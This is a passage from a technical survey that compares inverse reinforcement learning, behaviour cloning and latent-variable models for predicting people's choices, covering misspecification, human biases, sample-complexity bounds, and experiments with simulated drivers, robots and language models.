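Larger problems have too many policies for exact calculation. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a neural network that takes the state and a latent vector z of 1,000 numbers and returns action probabilities, so each z defines a policy. Training favours policies that earn a high reward and differ from one another. They then sample 50,000 policies, simulate one episode with each, and train a sequence model on these episodes to predict the next action from everything so far in the episode. None of these steps uses human data.

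The method was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The recordings covered three kitchen layouts and lasted about three minutes each. Every model had to predict a player's next action.

| Model | Human data used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Recordings of other games in the same layout | Much better than random |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | The current game so far | Nearly as good as cloning |
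| Boltzmann rationality | None | No better than random |
| Optimal play | None | No better than random |

Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model can score well just by predicting it. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out these actions, Boltzmann rationality did better but was still less accurate than the policy distribution, which was slightly less accurate than cloning. They also tried the policy distribution without the reward, starting from random policies. This version seemed to rival cloning mainly because it kept predicting "stay", and it did poorly on the other actions, so knowing the reward helped.

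The Boltzmann policy distribution fits neither of the two approaches compared here. It has a latent variable but doesn't learn from many people, and the experimenters supply its reward. Boltzmann rationality had the same reward, so the result suggests that it did badly because it treats choices as independent.

It does not test IRL, however. An IRL method could have inferred that the commuter likes the longer route, but Laidlaw and Dragan point out that a reward flexible enough to fit every habit would remove IRL's advantage with small amounts of data. They expect their choice model to improve reward inference too, but leave that to future work.

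### Which errors IRL tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines when IRL with the wrong choice model still finds an acceptable reward. A person with reward R* behaves according to one choice model, g, while the learner assumes another, f. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R that satisfies f(R) = g(R*). Under the paper's weaker standard, R is acceptable if it has the same optimal policies as R*. Under the stricter standard, R must rank all policies in the same order as R*.

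| Assumed choice model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the reward. Villin and colleagues use this fact in their work on transferring rewards between environments. They also cover a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal. If some reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour, the learned reward transfers about as well as that behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error.

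The Boltzmann row shows that the best action is preserved in the places observed, but this does little to guarantee accurate forecasts elsewhere. Suppose someone with *a* = 1 and *b* = 4.2 takes the better route on 90 per cent of trips, however much better it is. In three offices, the tiled route is longer than the carpeted one by 2, 4 and 6 metres. The tiles are better in the first two offices and the carpet in the third, so the person takes the tiles with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. An analyst fits the Boltzmann model to unlimited trips from two of the offices, then forecasts the person's choices in the office left out.

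| Extra metres in the offices observed | Inferred *a* | Inferred *b* | Forecast for tiles in the other office | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 and 6 | 2.2 | 11.0 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

Each fit is perfect in the two offices observed, but the inferred dislike of walking ranges from zero to more than twice its true value. As with the straight line and the curve, the estimate depends on where the data came from. No pair of weights fits all three offices, so using all of them produces a compromise that depends on how many trips each office supplied.

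The inferred reward can also depend on the fitting method. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, call misspecification "the norm rather than exception" in a class of economic models. They argue that when the model is misspecified, different estimators estimate different quantities, whereas with a correct model they would estimate the same quantity and differ only in efficiency. Two IRL algorithms can therefore infer different rewards for a person from the same demonstrations, however many there are.

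The 2023 paper proves that, for almost any natural choice model, IRL can guarantee exactly the right optimal policies only if the discount factor and the transition dynamics are exactly right. It presumes, however, that small errors lead to similar policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the error in the reward can be. Its distance between two rewards ignores potential shaping, scale and other changes that don't affect how the rewards rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical and at most 1.

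They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong, however slightly, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards. Potential shaping explains why. Suppose a state has a potential of 1,000. Shaping with γ = 0.99 changes nothing for someone who discounts at 0.99, but it gives someone who discounts at 0.98 a bonus of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for entering that state. A larger potential can produce the same bonus when the discount factors are closer. The same bound applies if the assumed transition dynamics are slightly wrong.

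Another theorem shows that, for any continuous choice model, including Boltzmann rationality, two almost identical policies can come from rewards that are almost as far apart as possible. In the coffee kitchen, a person who takes the tiles on 50.1 per cent of trips slightly prefers them, while a person who takes them on 49.9 per cent slightly prefers the carpet. Their rewards rank the routes in opposite orders, so the distance between the rewards is 1.

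Confusing these two people would make almost no difference to forecasts of trips in that kitchen. The theorem is a serious problem for learning what people want, which is Skalse and Abate's main concern, but it has little bearing on forecasts in familiar places. These are also worst-case results over large sets of rewards. The discounting example needs a reward with a potential of 1,000 in one state, and a reward that depends only on metres and carpet cannot take that form. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards as one way around their results, provided that the restricted set still contains the true reward.

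### Putting biases into the model

A natural response is to build known human biases into the choice model. One such bias is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. For example, a reward might be worth 1/(1 + 0.2D) of its face value after a delay of D days. Someone with this discounting prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, since these are worth $15.28 and $14.29 today. Thirty days later, the same person prefers $100 immediately to $110 the next day, which is now worth only $91.67. With ordinary discounting by a constant factor γ, preferences never reverse this way.

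Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use Bayesian inference to learn a person's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting and myopic planning. In a later essay, Steinhardt and Evans illustrate why this matters with the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can either relax or work, and working subtracts 1 from her reward. Finishing the paper earns a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. A fully rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice, who cares about the paper, leaves it until the last possible day.

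They ran IRL on her choices with two models. The first assumes that Alice is optimal apart from random noise of unknown size. After six days of her relaxing, it assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort of the work. When she finally writes the paper, its estimate of R ends up only slightly above its starting value. The second model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring. The bias matters for forecasting too, because an analyst who trusted the first model after six days would have expected her to miss the deadline.

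Assuming the wrong bias can be as misleading as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a researcher who assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

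A bias can also make behaviour more informative if the analyst models it correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with rewards on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so the move doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the preferred reward. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a related result for single yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, in which a person trades off two types of mistake. More uncertain decisions make this trade-off easier to identify, and they can reveal it exactly even if the person decides suboptimally. This setting doesn't include sequences of actions, which are the hard part of most IRL problems.

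Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data instead of specifying it. They treat behaviour as the output of a *planner*, a procedure that turns a reward and an environment into a policy. They represent the planner with a neural network built to imitate value iteration. Once the network is trained, they can infer a reward by adjusting it until the planner's output matches the demonstrations.

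Behaviour alone cannot determine both the reward and the planner, so the method needs extra assumptions. It assumes that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The analyst must also either know the person's reward in some of the tasks or assume that the person is close to optimal. If some rewards are known, the network learns the planner from those tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards in the other tasks. If the person is assumed to be close to optimal, the network learns the planner and rewards together, with a bias towards optimal planning.

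The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around a grid. Some discounted hyperbolically, some misjudged how likely their moves were to fail, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner with a neural network could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better overall, even when the experimenters supplied some of the true rewards. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise between flexible learning and built-in knowledge of human biases.

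### Good forecasts from wrong explanations

Steinhardt argues that unless a model is well specified, it can predict well and still get its hidden quantities wrong. His example is a model that uses purchases to infer how much consumers value different drinks. People want cold drinks on warm days, but the data omit the temperature. The model may attribute the effect to something that happened to vary with temperature, or it may underestimate how much people care about the difference between drinks. Its estimates of what people want are then wrong, but it can still predict purchases well under similar conditions.

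Long-term plans make this worse. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the actions. A model in which the person is pursuing the goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would bring its accuracy below 99 per cent. Selecting models by accuracy would favour the wrong explanation. The mistake appears when a shortcut to the goal becomes available, because the wrong model predicts that the person will carry on with the task.

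They argue that a correct understanding of the goal does not always improve predictions of the details, such as which parts of a subject someone studies. In language modelling, for example, linguistic theory says that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that used this structure predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a simple sequence.

Even excellent predictions of a person's behaviour in every situation leave some hidden quantities uncertain, such as what the person values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a guaranteed treatment were available. We could predict his behaviour across many hypothetical situations by assuming either that he values smoking or that he is addicted and doesn't value it.

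Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They assume that the observer already knows the person's complete policy, so more observation would not help. The observer wants to split the policy into a reward and a planner. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is to choose the planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward is.

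An especially troubling alternative reverses both the person's preferences and the way they choose. The coffee carrier has *a* = 1, *b* = 4.2 and β = 1. A second person, with *a* = −1, *b* = −4.2 and β = −1, likes walking and loves crossing carpets, but tends to choose whatever they like least. The Boltzmann formula gives both people the same probabilities in every possible office, so watching someone in a second environment doesn't help, although it resolved the ambiguity about *a* when the choice model was correct.

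Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both parts adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity cannot rule out the reversed person. Three absurd explanations are also about as short as any explanation can be:

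- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs the observed policy regardless.
- The person gets a reward for each action that the policy contains, and greedily collects it.
- The person gets a penalty for each of those actions, and greedily seeks penalties.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that a reasonable explanation of a person's behavior is longer, because it must specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate or for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture with supporting evidence, not a proof. But the result about reversal is enough to show that a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

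When a learner fits a line to a curve, the misfit eventually shows in the data. One reader of Steinhardt's essay objected that a capable learner would then try other models until it found one that was well specified. Trying other models doesn't help with the reversed coffee carrier, because both explanations fit perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions* about what counts as a reasonable reward or as approximately rational behaviour, and that observation cannot supply them. People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Requiring β to be positive is a small example, and it is enough to exclude the reversed carrier.

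### Do the objections apply to latent-variable models?

A latent-variable model with an action decoder predicts actions without assuming a fixed rule for how people turn rewards into choices. If its training data include many people like the one who takes the better route on 90 per cent of trips, in offices of all three shapes, it can learn the rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 directly. It can also learn shared mistakes, as ToMnet did when it predicted that agents would head for an object's old location. This is an advantage over an IRL method with a fixed choice model. Models with a reward decoder, such as Variational Preference Learning, lack this advantage because they turn rewards into choices with the same Boltzmann formula.

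The action decoders in this comparison usually assume that a person's hidden variable stays the same and that, once it is known, each choice is independent of the others. The coin-tosser violates both assumptions if the variable describes a person for life. The training data may not reveal the problem either. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of successive opinion polls that question different people. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her while 4 per cent switched away. As in the posterior-collapse example, one trip from each of many coffee carriers isn't enough. Only repeated records of the same person can show whether the hidden variable should stay fixed for each person or change over time.

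Whether the objections about hidden quantities matter depends on what the analyst uses the model for. If the aim is to forecast trips in a familiar kitchen, it doesn't matter whether the carrier prefers tiles or perversely avoids what they like, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is no more of a problem for IRL than for an action decoder. If the aim is to learn what the person wants, the action decoder avoids the objection only because it doesn't estimate preferences. Accurate forecasts don't justify labelling one of its hidden variables "careful". People with a high value of that variable may be looking after carpets, or may simply not know about the short cut, and a new sign pointing to it would change only the second group's behaviour.

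For both kinds of model, Steinhardt proposes accepting a hidden quantity if it leads to good predictions in a wide variety of situations, including ones very different from the training data. In the three-office example, a test in the third office would have exposed every wrong reward. He acknowledges that it is less clear how to train a model for situations that nobody has observed. The test also can't distinguish the two theories in Bob's case, because they predict the same actions.

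A richer choice model can raise IRL's maximum accuracy, but each habit or bias that varies between people is one more thing to estimate from the same ten trips. Other people's records can help here too. If most carriers take the better route on 90 per cent of trips, IRL can learn that part of the choice model from their records and use the newcomer's own trips to estimate only *a* and *b*.

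## When reward inference needs fewer demonstrations

If the choice model is roughly right, an analyst who knows *a* and *b* can predict a coffee carrier's route in any office, even one the carrier has never entered. Predicting the route only from a tally of the carrier's habits would require new observations in every office.

Suppose the carrier works across 50 offices, each with a tiled and a carpeted route whose lengths vary by office. A clone that treats each office separately has to fit 50 tile rates, whereas IRL fits two weights. By the k/(2n) approximation, the clone needs about 2,500 trips, spread evenly over the offices, to come within 0.01 of the lowest possible log-loss. IRL needs about 100, or two per office.

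### Short rewards and long policies

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, trace this argument for IRL to Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. They connect it with a common belief in computer science that, for many problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one. In IRL, a reward is used to check the behaviour that a policy has to produce.

In a maze, for example, the reward only has to mark the goal and the walls, while the policy has to specify a move in every cell. With 400 cells and four possible moves in each, there are 4⁴⁰⁰ possible policies, and identifying one takes 800 yes-or-no answers. Identifying one of 400 possible goals takes at most nine. A single demonstration that stops at the goal is enough, because a planner with a map can then work out the best move from every other cell. A policy cloned from the same demonstration learns moves only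 for the cells along its route.

The argument fails if the policy is simpler than the reward. Someone who always turns left out of the kitchen has a very simple policy, but no set of penalties for metres and carpet will reproduce it in every office. The argument also fails if the choice model is badly wrong, as it was for the person who took the better route on 90 per cent of trips regardless of how much better it was.

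IRL also gains nothing if its rewards can be as complicated as the clone's policies. Swamy and colleagues prove a version of this for language models that learn from comparisons of pairs of responses. Fitting a reward to the comparisons and then optimising the model for that reward gives the same policy as fitting the model to the comparisons directly, provided that the possible rewards correspond exactly to the possible policies and the optimisation is exact.

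In their experiments, however, the procedure with a separate reward did better. They used both procedures to train models to summarise text, with the same comparisons, starting model and optimiser, and GPT-4o preferred the summaries from the models trained with a separate reward. Nearly tripling the number of examples the model practised on made little difference, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Their preferred explanation is that neural networks learn simple functions from less data. A reward network may therefore find a simple reward quickly, even if it is large enough to represent a complicated one. In support of this, a reward network much smaller than the summarising model picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size.

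Swamy and colleagues present this only as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. If it is right, it suggests that a reward decoder in a latent-variable model could learn from fewer comparisons than an action decoder. But their experiments fit one reward to everybody, so they don't test whether a model can identify a new person's tastes.

### Simulated drivers

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) tested the argument in a driving simulation in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction). A robot car starts in the middle of three lanes, ahead of a car with a simulated human driver. Further ahead, two trucks block the middle and right lanes. The robot does best by merging left in front of the human, but to plan this it has to predict that the human will make room.

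In the reward-based model, the driver maximises a weighted sum of five features, such as forward progress and distance from other cars, and IRL infers the weights. The "black-box" model is a neural network that predicts the driver's actions from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. The researchers first trained both models on a driver alone on the road. The robot then planned its route using each model's predictions, and the researchers measured the reward it earned.

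In the first experiment, the simulated driver behaved exactly as the reward-based model assumed.

| Model of the driver | Further training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inferred by IRL | Driver near a car moving at constant speed | Robot merged in front from the start and improved with data |
| Black box | The same | Robot never learned to merge in front |
| Black box | The robot's own encounters with the driver | No improvement |
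| Black box | Own encounters, plus some in which the robot already drove optimally | Similar reward to IRL, with about ten times as much data |
| None (robot learned by trial and error) | The robot's own attempts | Much lower reward, despite several orders of magnitude more data |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because both models had the same data. The reward-based model did better because one of its features, distance from other cars, implies that a driver will slow down for a car that moves in front. The black box's training data included only mild reactions to another car, and it could not extrapolate to stronger ones. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the reward-based model could have become stuck too if nothing in its training had indicated that drivers react to other cars.

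They then replaced the driver with eight others that broke the model's assumptions. One had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, one panicked when a car came close behind, and one tried to stay in front of the robot. The reward-based model also did better with these drivers when data was limited. Given enough data, the black box matched it in most cases but never surpassed it.

The reward-based model helped the robot even though its prediction was wrong. It predicted that the driver who wanted to stay in front would slow down, so the robot merged. Merging helped only because the robot's planner, which looked just a few steps ahead, would otherwise have been too cautious. Swamy and colleagues expect that a black-box model with the right data would usually perform better eventually. An earlier conference version under the same title, by Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, reported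 that it did.

The tenfold difference in data therefore applies to a task in which the reward-based model was exactly right, and it measures the robot's success, not the accuracy of the forecasts. It also compares the reward-based model only with cloning. The black box learned about one simulated driver at a time and had no data on how drivers differ.

### Choices between gambles

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* describes a 2015 competition to predict how often people would choose one gamble over another. With data on 90 pairs of gambles, models by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory.

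Expected utility theory, the oldest of these theories, gives the probability of choosing a gamble as proportional to

exp(Σ pᵢ·u(xᵢ)),

where the gamble pays xᵢ with probability pᵢ and u(xᵢ) is how much the person values that payment. This is the Boltzmann formula with u as the reward, so estimating u from people's choices is a simple form of reward inference. Prospect theory is similar but replaces pᵢ with a function of pᵢ, because people often treat unlikely outcomes as likelier than they are, or the reverse.

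In the large dataset, a model that mixed such theories predicted as well as the unconstrained network and reached high accuracy with far less data. A reward with a good choice model can thus keep its early advantage as data accumulate. The evidence for rewards in particular is weaker for small datasets, since the winner in 2015 was a collection of rules of thumb. All these models predict the choices of a group, so the results don't show how quickly any of them would learn one person's preferences.

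### Counting the candidates

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show how the number of possible policies affects the data that cloning needs. Let Π be a finite list of policies that includes the person's own. If a clone chooses the policy that makes n demonstrations most probable, then with probability at least 1 − δ

D² ≤ 2·ln(|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies on the list. D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the predicted and actual distributions of whole trajectories. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common.

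The same bound applies to IRL by maximum likelihood. Each candidate reward, together with the choice model, implies one policy, so the number of candidate rewards replaces |Π|. For the 50 offices, suppose the clone allows ten possible tile rates in each office, which makes 10⁵⁰ tables, and IRL allows ten values each for *a* and *b*, which makes 100 rewards. Suppose both lists include the carrier's true behaviour. Then about 2,360 trips are enough to bring D² below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence for the clone, and about 150 are enough for IRL.

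Foster and colleagues also weaken an older argument for IRL. A clone that makes one mistake may end up in a situation the expert never faced, where it makes more mistakes. Earlier analyses therefore allowed the clone's loss to grow with the square of the number of steps. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that a clone trained with log-loss loses at most

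8R·ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward. The number of steps matters only if it increases R or the number of candidate policies. For instance, if every step can earn a reward of up to 1, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, not its square. This requires a clone that uses the same parameters at every step, as most do. The argument for IRL then rests mainly on having fewer candidates, although Foster and colleagues mention earlier work in which IRL with known dynamics copes better with long tasks.

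When the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many candidate rewards, so the number of weights matters instead of the number of candidates. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour start from a classical result for large samples. If each action has only one possible outcome and the person follows the model, the expected excess log-loss per trajectory is about d/(2n), where d is the number of weights. This is the k/(2n) approximation applied to whole trajectories. Their theorem gives a bound for IRL of the same order for finite samples, shrinking in proportion to 1/n, once n passes a threshold that depends on the features and on how random the choices are.

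They also prove that, in this setting, no method can estimate the weights with an error that shrinks faster than d/n, even when given their approximate values. When outcomes are uncertain, the guarantee can be weaker, because chance adds noise to the feature totals that IRL matches.

Cloning has a guarantee of the same order if the policy depends on d features in a similarly simple way. In the 50 offices, a clone could take the difference in length between the routes as an input. It would then be a logistic regression with two weights, one for the extra metres and one for the carpet, and would need the same 100 trips as IRL. Keeping a separate tally for each office was a weak baseline to compare IRL against.

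IRL has a more durable advantage when actions have distant consequences. Whether to turn left in a maze depends on where the turn eventually leads, which a short formula based on the next cell can't capture. On a road network, IRL with a 22-weight reward, as in the Pittsburgh taxi study, would need about 110 trips to come within 0.1 of the lowest possible log-loss per trip. A clone with a separate number for each of 1,000 two-way junctions would need about 5,000. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recommend IRL if a reward with few weights describes the expert but the policy is hard to write down, and cloning if the policy is simple and none of the candidate rewards leads to it.

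### Where the bounds cross

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares behavioral cloning with adversarial imitation. The adversarial method learns the reward from demonstrations and learns how the environment works by interacting with it. The table gives the number of demonstrations sufficient to come within ε of the expert's reward, leaving out constants and smaller terms. The total reward lies between 0 and 1, σ² is its variance, and |R| is the number of candidate rewards.

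| Expert's actions | Outcomes | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | Certain or uncertain | σ²·ln\|Π\| / ε² | σ²·ln\|R\| / ε² |
| Always the same in a given state | Uncertain | ln\|Π\| / ε | σ²·ln\|R\| / ε² |
| Always the same in a given state | Certain | ln\|Π\| / ε | ln\|R\| / ε |

If the expert's actions vary, as real people's do, the method with fewer candidates has the smaller bound at every level of error. The same is true if neither the actions nor the outcomes involve chance. If the expert is consistent but the outcomes involve chance, which method has the smaller bound can depend on the permitted error. A clone only has to copy the expert's actions, which don't involve chance. Adversarial imitation has to match how often the expert reaches each state, which does, so its bound grows faster as the permitted error shrinks.

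For the 400-cell maze, suppose moves sometimes fail and σ² is 0.25, its largest possible value. The logarithm of the number of policies is 400·ln 4, or about 555. If the reward only marks a goal, ln|R| is about 6. If it gives each cell one of three values, ln|R| is about 439. The next table includes the smaller term ln|R|/ε from Li and colleagues' bound, with the unknown constants set to 1.

| Permitted loss | Cloning | Adversarial, one goal | Adversarial, three values per cell |
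|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,500 | 210 | 15,400 |
| 1% | 55,000 | 15,600 | 1.1 million |
| 0.1% | 550,000 | 1.5 million | 110 million |

With a single goal, the two bounds cross at a permitted loss of about 0.27 per cent, where each is about 200,000 demonstrations. Adversarial imitation has the lower bound at any larger permitted loss. With three values per cell, cloning has the lower bound in every row.

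A method with a higher bound may still need fewer demonstrations in practice. The constants could also move the crossing point a long way. Li and colleagues' lower bound doesn't settle which method needs fewer demonstrations, because it leaves a gap of a factor of ln|R|.

They also tested the methods on three simulated robots, giving each method 64 demonstrations. The table shows each method's reward as a share of the expert's.

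| Method | Hopper | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 79% | 58% | 6% |
| Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning | 89% | 81% | 27% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 96% | 90% | 99% |

The results fit the theory's claim that a learned reward can make better use of scarce demonstrations, especially for the humanoid. But the adversarial methods also trained in the simulator, while cloning used only the demonstrations. The comparison also used only one amount of data, so it can't show how many more demonstrations cloning would need to catch up. The scores measure how well the robots moved, not how accurately each method predicted the expert's next action.

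In the extreme case, there is only one candidate reward, and the learner needs no demonstrations for training. This is how the Boltzmann policy distribution could predict the moves of Overcooked players.

### Demonstrations for language models

For a language model, a demonstration is a prompt paired with a good response. *Supervised fine-tuning*, the usual way to learn from such pairs, is behaviour cloning in which each action is the next word or part of a word. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply IRL to the same data. They train a reward network to score the demonstrated responses above the model's own, then use reinforcement learning to raise the model's score while keeping the model close to its starting point. They repeat both steps as the model improves.

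In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to write summaries from 10,000 examples written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model. In another, a 7-billion-parameter model learned from a collection of dialogues. Both models had undergone supervised fine-tuning beforehand.

| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | After IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries judged better than the larger model's | 24% | 33% |
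| Average on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 5.37 | 6.60 |
| Accuracy in picking the better of two responses | 55.9% | 69.8% |

The last row is the closest measure of preference prediction, because it tests whether the reward network ranks responses correctly. The improvement wasn't uniform. The reward network's accuracy on safety questions fell from 62 to 49 per cent, and the model's score on MMLU, one of the six benchmarks, fell from 59.7 to 58.1 per cent.

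Zeng and colleagues motivate IRL partly with the older theory that a cloned policy's losses grow with the square of the number of steps. Foster and colleagues' analysis makes this theory a less convincing explanation for the gains. Losses can still grow quadratically when the demonstrator's choices vary, but the lower bound Foster and colleagues prove for that case applies to every imitation method, including those that can ask the demonstrator for more help. The explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, that a good reward is simpler to learn than a good policy, fits better, although Zeng and colleagues didn't test it.

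IRL learned more than supervised fine-tuning from the same demonstrations, but it used more computation. Zeng and colleagues didn't vary the number of demonstrations, so their results don't show how many more supervised fine-tuning would need to match IRL. Most of their measures score the quality of an answer, and a good answer may differ from what the demonstrator would have written. The summarization experiment used no human demonstrations, because the summaries came from another language model trained on human preferences.

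### Candidate rewards and hidden types

The experiments with drivers, robots and language models are evidence about cloning. None of them includes a latent-variable model that has learned from other people how individuals differ. Such a model can also have a short list of candidates.

Suppose a latent-variable model has already learned how several types of carrier behave in all 50 offices. It then only has to choose a type for a newcomer, and Foster and colleagues' bound applies with the number of types in place of |Π|. With two types, about 74 trips are enough, half as many as for IRL with its 100 candidate rewards. With 1,000 types, it needs about 200, more than IRL does. But if the 100 rewards describe everyone, there are at most 100 types to learn, and by this bound a perfectly trained latent-variable model needs no more trips from the newcomer than IRL does.

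IRL's advantage is that it doesn't have to learn the types. A hundred types in 50 offices have 5,000 tile rates. Estimating each rate separately would take 180,000 trips by other people, at 36 trips per rate as in the earlier calculation. A neural network that takes the lengths of the routes as inputs could need far fewer, because what it learns from one office can apply to others. But if records of other people are scarce, the network may learn the wrong types, and its forecasts for a newcomer who fits none of them may be worse than those IRL would make from the same few trips.

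The carrier may also start work in a 51st office, where the detour over the tiles adds 20 metres instead of the usual 2 to 6. IRL can forecast the first trip there from the floor plan and its two weights, on metres and carpet. A latent-variable model can do the same if its reward decoder depends on metres and carpet in the same way. If a model has an action decoder instead and its training data included no detours this long, it may need several trips in the new office to forecast as well as IRL does on the first.
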